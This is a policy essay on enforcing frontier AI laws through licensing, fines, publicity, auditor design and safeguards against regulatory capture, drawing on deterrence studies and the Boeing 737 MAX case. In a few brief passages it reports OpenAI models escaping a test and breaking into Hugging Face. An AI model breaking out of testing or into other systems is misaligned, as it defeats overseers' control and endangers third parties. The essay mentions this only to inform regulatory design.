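Some models are never released to customers, and others stay inside the company for months first. Stopping one of these would hardly inconvenience the public, so a threat to do so would be credible if the regulator had the power and knew the model existed. Usually it would lack both the power and the knowledge, because there would be no service to block and no customers to complain. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, so withdrawing a product from sale would not have stopped them. The regulator would need power over training and internal use,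 as well as staff or evaluators inside the company.

Suspension is close to useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because no order can delete the copies that people already have. Fines would still work against a developer with assets to lose, but only a rule that applies before publication could prevent the harm.

### Licences for frontier AI

A licence would give the regulator that earlier control. The developer would need approval before training a model above some threshold of computing power or spending, and again before using the model internally, selling it or publishing its weights. At each stage it would have to show that it had completed specified safety tests. If it skipped them or misled the regulator, the regulator could refuse the next approval or suspend an existing one.

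Sam Altman made a similar proposal to the US Senate in May 2023, asking for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing law that September. Markus Anderljung and colleagues also discussed licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), as a stronger alternative to penalties after the fact.

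The main advantage of licensing for enforcement is that the company has to persuade the regulator. A regulator has to prove a violation to fine a developer, but it can withhold a licence until it sees better evidence. Refusing approval also disrupts only the developer's business, since nobody else relies on the model yet.

Critics suspect that large companies like licences because small ones can't afford them. If each application cost $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, that would be 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion, but 4% for one with $500 million. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry further and become unworkable as training got cheaper and more people could build powerful models without permission.

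The worry about concentration is serious, but a high licensing threshold would address much of it. A company that spends billions of dollars on training can afford $20 million for safety tests, and one that spends much less would not need a licence. The suspicion that incumbents want licences also fits poorly with what Altman told senators in 2025, that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The second criticism is harder to answer, because if training costs keep falling, the regulator must either lower the threshold and burden many more companies, or leave dangerous models outside it.

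Licences would also delay useful work. If a review took three months, patients and scientists would wait three months longer to benefit from the model. Drug regulation offers some evidence that the loss can be large. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by more than half after a 1962 law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Other researchers thought that part of the fall had other causes, because new drugs also became scarcer in countries without such a law.

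A deadline would limit the delay. For example, the developer could go ahead after 45 days unless the regulator had given specific reasons to refuse. But if the regulator had too few experts to meet the deadline, it would let some dangerous models through.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to license companies or models. If a developer held one licence for all its models, revoking it would be like excluding Pfizer from Medicare, a punishment too severe to use. Revocation could also leave the remaining developers with less competition, as Cruise's departure did for Waymo. A separate licence for each model would let the regulator stop one dangerous release while the company kept serving customers with older models.

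## What studies of many companies find about deterrence

The HSBC, Pfizer, Volkswagen and Cruise cases are well known because something went badly wrong, so they reveal little about how many other companies obeyed the law because they feared punishment. Studies of hundreds of companies can include both those that broke the law and those that obeyed it. Most of these studies concern pollution, workplace safety or financial misconduct, and none of those below covers AI developers.

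### The average effect of punishment

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, tried to find every study in English that tested whether legal measures reduce corporate crime. They wrote the review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy research. They searched 41 databases and other sources using 69 terms, and accepted experiments, before-and-after comparisons and correlational studies. A study had to measure offending, though this could be what people said they would do in a hypothetical case. The search found 265 eligible studies, but many did not report enough data to calculate an effect, and the review summarised 106.

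The reviewers sorted the measures into six kinds: new laws; punitive sanctions such as fines and prosecution; non-punitive actions such as warning letters; regulatory policies, chiefly inspections; combinations of these; and everything else. They calculated 25 average effects for different kinds of measure and study. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce them), and none of those four was for punitive sanctions alone.

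The results for punitive sanctions leaned towards deterrence. In the ten studies that correlated punishment with companies' compliance at one point in time, the average correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation that small accounts for less than 1% of the differences in compliance between companies. Weaker studies, such as those that were not experiments or did not control for other influences, tended to find larger effects, as did older studies. Simpson and colleagues called their findings "inconclusive".

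Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did so only in some types of study. Combinations of measures reduced offending by both individuals and companies more consistently. They recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by a mixture of other tools.

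The finding on combinations is weaker than it sounds, because the 2014 review's category included studies that had only added together people's answers about how likely they thought an inspection or a prosecution was. Such studies can show that people who fear the authorities offend less, but not that a regulator with several tools does better than a regulator with one.

In *In Search of Donald Campbell*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (2016) found the conclusions credible within the limits of the data. The result supports the approach he is known for, in which regulators start with persuasion and punish companies that won't cooperate, so he is not a neutral judge. But he accepted that nobody yet knew which mixture works. He also argued that researchers should care less about violations than about the deaths, injuries and damage that the rules exist to prevent. That applies to AI too,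 because regulators would learn very little about the risk of a catastrophe from a fall in late filings.

### Why a weak average does not show that punishment fails

The average for punitive sanctions is very uncertain. The data on companies are compatible with no deterrence, but also with a correlation of 0.18, more than twice the estimate. The reviewers also had to combine very different violations, because "corporate crime" covers everything from a price-fixing cartel to a missing safety sign. A later paper by four of the researchers, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), argues that this makes such averages problematic.

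An average also mixes strong punishments with weak ones. If most fines are small compared with the gain from breaking the rules, as fines on drug companies seem to have been, a study of typical fines will find little deterrence even if large fines work well. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, concludes that financial penalties seem to work only when they are very high, and then only for a short time.

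In *How to Punish a Corporation*, van Rooij and Fine write that punishment may not deter anyone until the chance of it passes some threshold, and that many companies don't know how regulators enforce the law. They also point out that agencies often fail to collect their fines. The effect of uncollected fines is poor evidence of how well fines deter companies that have to pay them.

Causation can also run the other way, because regulators punish the worst offenders. Punishment and offending therefore often appear together even when punishment works. In a study of American paper mills, a simple analysis found that mills that had received formal warnings went on to violate their pollution limits significantly more often than others. That effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for regulators' tendency to target the worst mills.

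Finally, comparing punished companies with unpunished ones misses deterrence that works on both. Suppose a fine on one mill cuts the share of months with a violation from 3% to 1% at every mill in the state. Comparing the fined mill with its neighbours would show no effect, although the fine prevented two-thirds of the violations.

### Fines and publicity that affect other companies

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges every month, so the data showed violations even when no inspector had visited. The mills committed 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

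In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. The fine deterred the other mills in the state almost as much as the one that was fined. The effect shrank to about 27% in the second year. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine.

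The size of the fine can hardly explain such a large response. The mills were apparently learning whether their regulator was willing to punish anyone. A threat is not credible without that willingness, and a statute cannot supply it. Compliance was also cheap, since a mill could often achieve it through better maintenance and more attentive staff, so a modest fine could outweigh the gain from a violation.

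Twenty-four fines is a small sample, and some may have been part of a wider crackdown that would have frightened the mills even without the fines. The study controlled for inspections and warnings, but not for everything else a newly strict regulator might do. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between punishment and offending.

Publicity can also deter companies that the regulator never visits. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, began issuing a press release whenever a penalty passed a cutoff, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened around workplaces fined just above the cutoff with what happened around those fined just below it. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so it is almost as if OSHA had chosen at random which to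 publicise.

After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020). Injuries also fell, which answers Braithwaite's complaint about counting only violations. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. In slides for a 2022 talk, Johnson reported improvements at workplaces in the same industry up to 50 kilometres (about 30 miles) away.

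The press releases worked mainly through employees. Companies improved only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity helps workers only if they have some power to make demands. AI developers have few unions, but their researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. A published finding that a developer had skipped a safety test might therefore worry its managers more than a $1 million penalty. It would have less effect if researchers were afraid to speak up, and the three researchers OpenAI fired said their colleagues might be.

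California gives up this advantage by keeping developers' incident reports confidential, which hides the company's name from employees, rival developers and customers.

### Who pays the auditor

The best experiment on enforcement concerns auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. The going price was often below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors sometimes didn't take them.

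Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
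- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character.

The plants' average emissions then fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. Better detection reduced pollution because punishment was likely to follow. The dirtiest plants improved the most. They had the most to fear from accurate readings, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for emissions far above the limit.

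The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Its results are still a serious warning for Illinois, where AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The state's ban on financial interests doesn't remove an auditor's wish to be rehired the next year. Gujarat's auditors misreported despite safeguards that included a limit of three consecutive years with the same plant and the threat of losing certification.

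Illinois could copy most of the Gujarat system even with only five or six developers. Each developer could pay into a fund, and the state could choose the auditors and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Finding enough qualified people would be harder, since many AI safety experts have worked for one of the developers or hope to.

### Higher penalties for repeat violators

Regulators usually punish repeat violators more severely. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts serious air polluters on a list of "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and larger fines. An early version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that joined the list after a leak in 2011. It paid twice the usual fine for its next minor release. It left the list in 2013, after investing twice in pollution controls.

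Blundell and colleagues (2020) used seven years of records, covering almost every plant in the most polluting industries, to estimate what fines, inspections and investments cost the plants. They then simulated a system that fined all violators equally. Under that system, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and keeping damage at its actual level would require 519% more in fines. Raising fines for repeat violations lets a regulator influence companies with fines that it mostly doesn't have to impose, because a plant on its first violation invests to avoid the penalty for its third.

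These results come from a model and depend on plants weighing future penalties roughly as the researchers assumed. *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) seems to suggest the opposite. It found that a little extra punishment for water pollution prevented ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at companies that rarely offended.

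A threat is easier to maintain against a company that seldom offends, because the regulator seldom has to carry it out. Each punishment takes staff time, incurs court fees and causes political trouble. Suppose a regulator threatens two companies with a $1 million penalty per violation, and one still commits ten violations a year while the other commits one. To keep its threat believable, the regulator must punish the first company ten times a year and the second only once.

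The two results are compatible. The water regulators already punished frequent violators far more harshly than others, so widening the gap was wasteful. Blundell and colleagues likewise found that escalating penalties more steeply than the agency already did would do little. Some escalation seems very valuable, but further escalation seems much less so.

New York's AI law, which sets a higher penalty for repeat violations, is therefore better structured than California's, which has a flat maximum, but both penalties are too small for the difference to matter to a large developer. Escalating penalties would deter more if the later steps were a limit on new releases or a suspension.

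### When markets punish a company

A fine may be only a small part of what a violation costs a company. Customers may leave, lenders may charge more interest, and suppliers may want payment in advance. To estimate this loss of reputation, economists measure how much the company's market value falls on the news and subtract the fines and other direct costs. The rest is what investors expect the company to lose because people no longer trust it.

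Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that damage to reputation from accounting fraud made up two-thirds of the fall in a company's value and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. If a company lost $100 million in value, about $67 million would come from damage to its reputation and about $9 million from legal penalties. Most of the rest would be value that had never existed, because the false accounts had inflated the share price.

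In pollution cases, however, companies' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005). Mirova's summary of the study says the sample had 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with documented fines for 148. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent cases added and again found no significant loss of reputation on average.

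*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found both patterns among British financial firms. The UK is a good place to measure reputational loss because its regulators announced each case only once, when they imposed the penalty, so share prices reacted to all the news at once. The loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fine when a firm had wronged its customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had harmed only people who did no business with it. A 2011 version of the study found that share prices rose slightly after fines in this second group of cases.

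This makes sense if customers and investors mainly look after themselves. A client who learns that a bank has cheated other clients has good reason to switch banks. But someone who buys paper gets the same paper whether or not the mill poisons a river, and may even pay less if it does. People who live along the river can complain or sue, but they aren't the mill's customers, so they have no business to take away.

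Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that penalties should be much greater for harming third parties. Their results suggest that a company fined $100 million for cheating customers might lose nearly $900 million more from damage to its reputation, for a total of almost $1 billion. To make the company lose as much for harming third parties, the fine itself would have to be almost ten times as large. This ratio is an average from one industry, so it is only a rough guide.

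The European Union allows fines of up to 10% of turnover under competition law, where the victims are often a company's own customers, but only up to 3% for mismanaging the catastrophic risks of AI.

Most victims of an AI catastrophe would probably be third parties. If terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the people killed would have no connection to the developer, and its customers would learn nothing new about how well the model writes code. Evidence from pollution cases suggests that damage to the developer's reputation might add surprisingly little to its legal costs. The argument that developers will be careful to protect their reputations is therefore weakest for the harms the new laws are meant to prevent.

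Some accidents that harm outsiders would also frighten customers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, any company running those models on its own network had reason to worry that they could break into its systems too. A disaster that killed thousands of people might also lead to bans or lawsuits large enough to frighten investors. Studies of ordinary fines can't show how markets would react to that. But a developer decides how careful to be before any accident happens, and if it thinks a disaster is very unlikely, the prospect of public outrage may not influence it much.

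### What applies to a few very large AI developers

The deterrent effect on other companies should carry over well to AI, because there are few developers and they watch how the state treats their rivals. But the effect on the mills fell by more than half in the second year, so a regulator that brought one case every five years might have to rebuild its reputation each time.

Deterring AI developers would take larger fines than the $48,000 average that deterred mills. The mills could comply by maintaining their equipment, while an AI developer may have to delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But large companies don't automatically face larger penalties. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, found no significant relationship between the size of a polluter and the size of its penalty.

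Fining a paper mill also does a state very little harm, so the regulators in these studies rarely faced the severe form of the commitment problem. The studies show what happens once a regulator has decided to punish, but they are less useful for predicting whether a government would punish a developer that its own agencies depend on.

Regulators will also find it much harder to learn what works. The study of paper mills used almost 33,000 monthly observations. With five developers, a fall from two known violations one year to one the next could easily be chance. And no one can estimate from experience how far a penalty reduces the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Regulators will have to rely on indirect measures, such as whether developers complete their safety tests and how often models escape the developers' control.

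Regulators can easily observe the violations in most of these studies, which is the largest difference from frontier AI. A mill's permit states how much it may discharge, and the mill reports its actual discharge every month. An employee who falsifies the report can go to prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. By contrast, an AI developer's safety framework may promise only "appropriate" testing. Violations would be easier to observe if the law set minimum tests, especially if outsiders repeated a random sample of them, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

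## Regulatory capture: Boeing, the aviation regulator and the wider evidence

Studies of deterrence mostly assume that regulators want to enforce the rules. According to theories of regulatory capture, they may not. A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense, so it may ignore violations that it could easily detect and punish.

An industry can capture its regulator in several ways. It can spend money on lobbying and election campaigns, so that politicians weaken the law or press officials to enforce it leniently. It can hire former officials, which gives those still in office a reason not to antagonize a possible future employer. This movement of staff between government and industry is called the revolving door. The industry may also control most of the information the regulator needs. And officials who work with a company's engineers for years may come to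 share their outlook without noticing.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The best-known account of regulatory capture is a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, though he never used that phrase in it (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The state can keep out competitors or hold up prices, and the industry gives politicians votes and money in return. Consumers lose, but a compact group of producers can organise more easily than they can (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $2 each and brings five companies $40 million each. Any of the companies would spend a few million dollars to keep the rule, but hardly any consumer would give up an afternoon to fight it.

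Stigler thought that researchers could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. But almost every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could contradict. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move.

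Much famous evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public while gradually adopting the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

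They admit that their test may miss some real cases, since companies rarely write down an intention to corrupt a regulator. But a looser test could mistake a losing group's complaint for evidence of capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured, even when the researcher gave everyone the same definition.

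Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the state abolished or replaced the regulation.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Investigators found that Boeing had not told key staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about changes to the software before the agency certified the plane and decided what training pilots needed, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

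The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to help approve designs for decades, because it could never inspect every part of an aircraft itself. It used to appoint individual Boeing engineers, who reported to the agency. From 2009 it authorised Boeing to run its own unit for this work. Boeing chose the employees who approved designs for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

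In September 2020, after an 18-month inquiry, the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee reported that Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required simulator training, and powerful new software could have made regulators insist on it. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but nobody told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in that role said they had experienced undue pressure.

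The inquiry also criticised the FAA. FAA specialists had warned that debris from a failing engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, but managers overruled them and accepted Boeing's design. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

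### Capture or too few experts

Another explanation is that the FAA wanted to do its job but lacked the staff. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA had too few specialists and had not fully understood MCAS, partly because Boeing had given it fragmented information. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was basically sound.

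The rudder cable case fits the theory of capture best. FAA staff had found the problem, so more staff would not have helped. Even this case doesn't fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because the managers may have sincerely believed the risk was small.

The MCAS case fits regulatory capture less well. Boeing's employees misled the FAA, apparently because they thought it might demand more training if it understood the software. This suggests that the agency still had some independence, since they would not have needed to mislead a regulator that would agree to anything. If the FAA had had more engineers with the time to question Boeing's account, it might well have discovered the change to the software.

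The two explanations overlap, though, because an industry can lobby to keep its regulator small. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets rules or enforcement weakened. Boeing and other manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law that took effect 24 days before the first crash. The law came too late to affect the MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017, but it shows that policy was moving toward more delegation.

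The evidence supports weak capture of the FAA, mostly through its dependence on Boeing for information, but not strong capture. Flying on American airlines remained extremely safe, and few passengers would have been better off without the FAA. A frontier AI developer has a similar information advantage over its regulator because it writes its own safety framework and runs most of the tests.

Congress partly reversed course in December 2020. It required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began to return that job to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

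### Three deals with prosecutors

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement in which Boeing admitted responsibility (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, Fifth Circuit, 2026). Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

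On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to its *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The table compares the first agreement with the two deals that followed.

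| | 2021 deferred prosecution agreement | 2024 plea agreement | 2025 non-prosecution agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Money for victims' families | $500 million | For the court to decide | $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | $455 million | $455 million |
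| Outside oversight | None | Independent monitor for three years | A consultant chosen by Boeing |
| Outcome | Boeing broke it | The judge rejected it | In force |

The 2021 agreement also included $1.77 billion for airlines that had bought the plane.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the guilty plea in December 2024. He objected to a clause about considering diversity when choosing the monitor, and to the court's limited say over the monitor's selection and work. Many of the families had opposed the plea as too lenient, but the rejection led to a weaker agreement. O'Connor scheduled a trial for June 2025, and in May, under the new Trump administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and agreed not to prosecute.

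Prosecutors argued that a trial might end without further punishment for Boeing (Fortune, 2025). Forkner's acquittal made that a reasonable worry. But Boeing had already admitted the facts and had agreed to plead guilty the year before, so the case was fairly strong.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of air travel (FlightGlobal). He noted that the government had earlier thought Boeing's failure to reform justified a guilty plea and a monitor. But he held that a judge can't refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with the government about the public interest. He found that the government had given real reasons and had not acted in bad faith, and he refused the families' request for a special prosecutor (Casady (2025), in *Boeing Won’t Face Criminal Charges Over 737 Max Crashes*).

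The families' appeal failed in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called the challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In April the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

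A deferred prosecution agreement deters a company from breaking it only if prosecutors will respond with harsher punishment. Boeing broke its agreement and received a second agreement instead of a conviction. It paid more, but the two criminal fines totaled $487.2 million, less than two days of its 2018 revenue.

### Punishing a company the state depends on

Boeing makes fighter jets, tankers and the president's aircraft, and it is one of the world's two large airliner makers. In March 2025, two months before prosecutors stopped seeking a conviction, the government chose it to build a new fighter, the F-47. A guilty plea could have threatened Boeing's contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, although agencies could have waived any restriction, according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. The possible loss of contracts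 made a conviction look dangerous, but the government largely controlled whether Boeing would lose them, as it did with HSBC's charter.

Nobody has shown that Boeing's importance to the armed forces decided the case. If it did, that would not necessarily be capture. Officials who spare a company because the country needs its aircraft may be acting, without any pressure from the company, in what they see as the public interest. Stricter rules on lobbying and on moving between government and industry jobs might help against capture, but they would not make the state less dependent on the company. To punish a company it depends on, the state needs other suppliers or a penalty that leaves the company able to keep supplying it.

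The FAA had such punishments. It grounded the MAX in March 2019, two days after China did, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 40 times the criminal fines, but did not stop the company from making military aircraft. After the panel blew out in 2024, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month. Boeing struggled to build even that many for over a year, so the cap cost it less than the asset cap cost Wells Fargo. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Even a partly captured regulator can act firmly once a danger is obvious, but the FAA grounded the MAX only after 346 people had died.

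Private lawsuits avoid some of the problem because juries don't have to consider whether a penalty would disrupt the supply of fighter jets. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim of the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). At that rate, compensation for all 346 deaths would total about $10 billion, though most families had already settled for undisclosed amounts. Suits against Boeing's directors have had mixed results. One suit over the crashes ended in a $237.5 million settlement in 2021, which insurers paid. A judge dismissed another suit about the failures that led to the 2024 blowout (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

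### Lenient bank supervisors

One case can't show how common capture is. The best statistical evidence on lenient regulators comes from *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), which studied American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting and rating. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners more often raised the ratings again.

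Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. Comparing state-supervised banks with federally supervised ones would prove little, because a weak bank may choose the easier regulator. The examiners alternate on a 12- or 18-month schedule fixed by law. If the state inspects a bank in even years and a federal agency inspects it in odd years, there is no reason for the bank to be in worse shape every odd year. A consistent difference across thousands of banks must therefore come from the examiners.

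That is strong evidence that the state examiners were more lenient, though not that they were wrong. States with a wider gap between state and federal ratings had more bank failures, and banks with a wider gap were more likely to get into serious trouble later. The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations, but they found no sign that the stricter federal examinations reduced lending, which would have been the obvious harm from excessive strictness.

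The reasons for the leniency are less settled than the difference in ratings. State examiners were especially lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they were trying to protect the local economy. They were also more lenient in states that spent less of their budget on training. Measures of corruption did not explain the difference, and states whose examiners often left for jobs in finance were stricter than others. However, an earlier version by Agarwal and colleagues (2012) had said that capture explained part of the variation. State regulators were also especially lenient with large banks, which pay them higher fees but also employ more people and are harder to understand.

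These results complicate the earlier argument that a state can threaten a large company more credibly than the federal government can. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its officials have local jobs and tax revenue to protect. New York and Illinois may find it easier to be strict.

### Does the revolving door make regulators lenient?

An official who hopes for a job in industry might go easy on future employers, or might enforce the law aggressively to show off skills those employers would pay for. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested both possibilities using data on 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

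The study compared cases handled by lawyers who later joined law firms with cases handled by their colleagues, looking at the damages, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Lawyers who left for law firms won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but did not differ on the other two measures. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC were tougher on all three. Damages were 28% higher for lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for such work than for those who joined a firm with a typical amount.

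The SEC did not assign cases at random, so the best lawyers may simply have won more and then received better offers. The researchers adjusted for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, and the result held. They also found some weaker outcomes among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The largest gap is that they could not see cases the SEC never brought. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so most safely by dropping an investigation before anyone outside the SEC heard of it.

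Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, looked at the careers of about 35,000 current and former bank regulators who had posted their CVs online. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The pattern held when they compared different states in the same year, so a national boom or crisis can't explain it.

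This is weaker evidence than the SEC study, because it doesn't link individual regulators' decisions to their next jobs. Banks in trouble may hire former regulators for help with a crackdown, even if they also reward individual favours. Lucca and colleagues think the results fit a different problem, in which regulators gain from complicated rules because industry will later pay for people who understand them, but they warn that their test is not conclusive.

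Other studies do find favouritism. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study which found that American broadcasting and telephone regulators who went on to work in the industry voted for it more often in their last year in office. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, especially in years when those firms were hiring. Applications are assigned to examiners within a technical field more or less at random, so the difference is probably not just due to better inventions.

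Share prices rose by 0.6% on average when financial firms announced that they had hired a former regulator, according to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*. The rise does not show whether investors valued the former regulators' expertise or their influence. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on the SEC inconclusive.

Differences in the kind of decision may explain much of the disagreement. SEC lawyers fight cases in public, where toughness can impress a future employer, whereas a patent examiner can do an applicant a favour that few people will notice. An AI official who decides in private whether a safety framework is adequate would be more like the patent examiner, so the reassuring results about SEC lawyers may not apply.

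### Which safeguards work

Some of the best evidence supports having overlapping regulators, but it matters how they divide the work. Until the 1990s, state and federal examiners both inspected many state banks every year. Reforms then had them take turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks, before and after the change, with similar banks that had a single federal regulator throughout. Once the examiners began alternating, the state banks received more favourable ratings. Alternation saved money, but it left the more lenient examiner in sole charge half the time.

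A strict regulator therefore helps most when a lenient one cannot take its place. AI developers face several enforcers at once, and California's attorney general cannot cancel a case New York brings. This arrangement is better than the one the banks had, provided each enforcer can get the information it needs.

Another safeguard is to rotate officials. In a laboratory experiment published in 2004, the economist Klaus Abbink found that players acting as companies paid smaller bribes when they faced a different official each round. But capture seldom involves outright bribes, and an official learning to judge AI safety tests would lose useful knowledge with every move.

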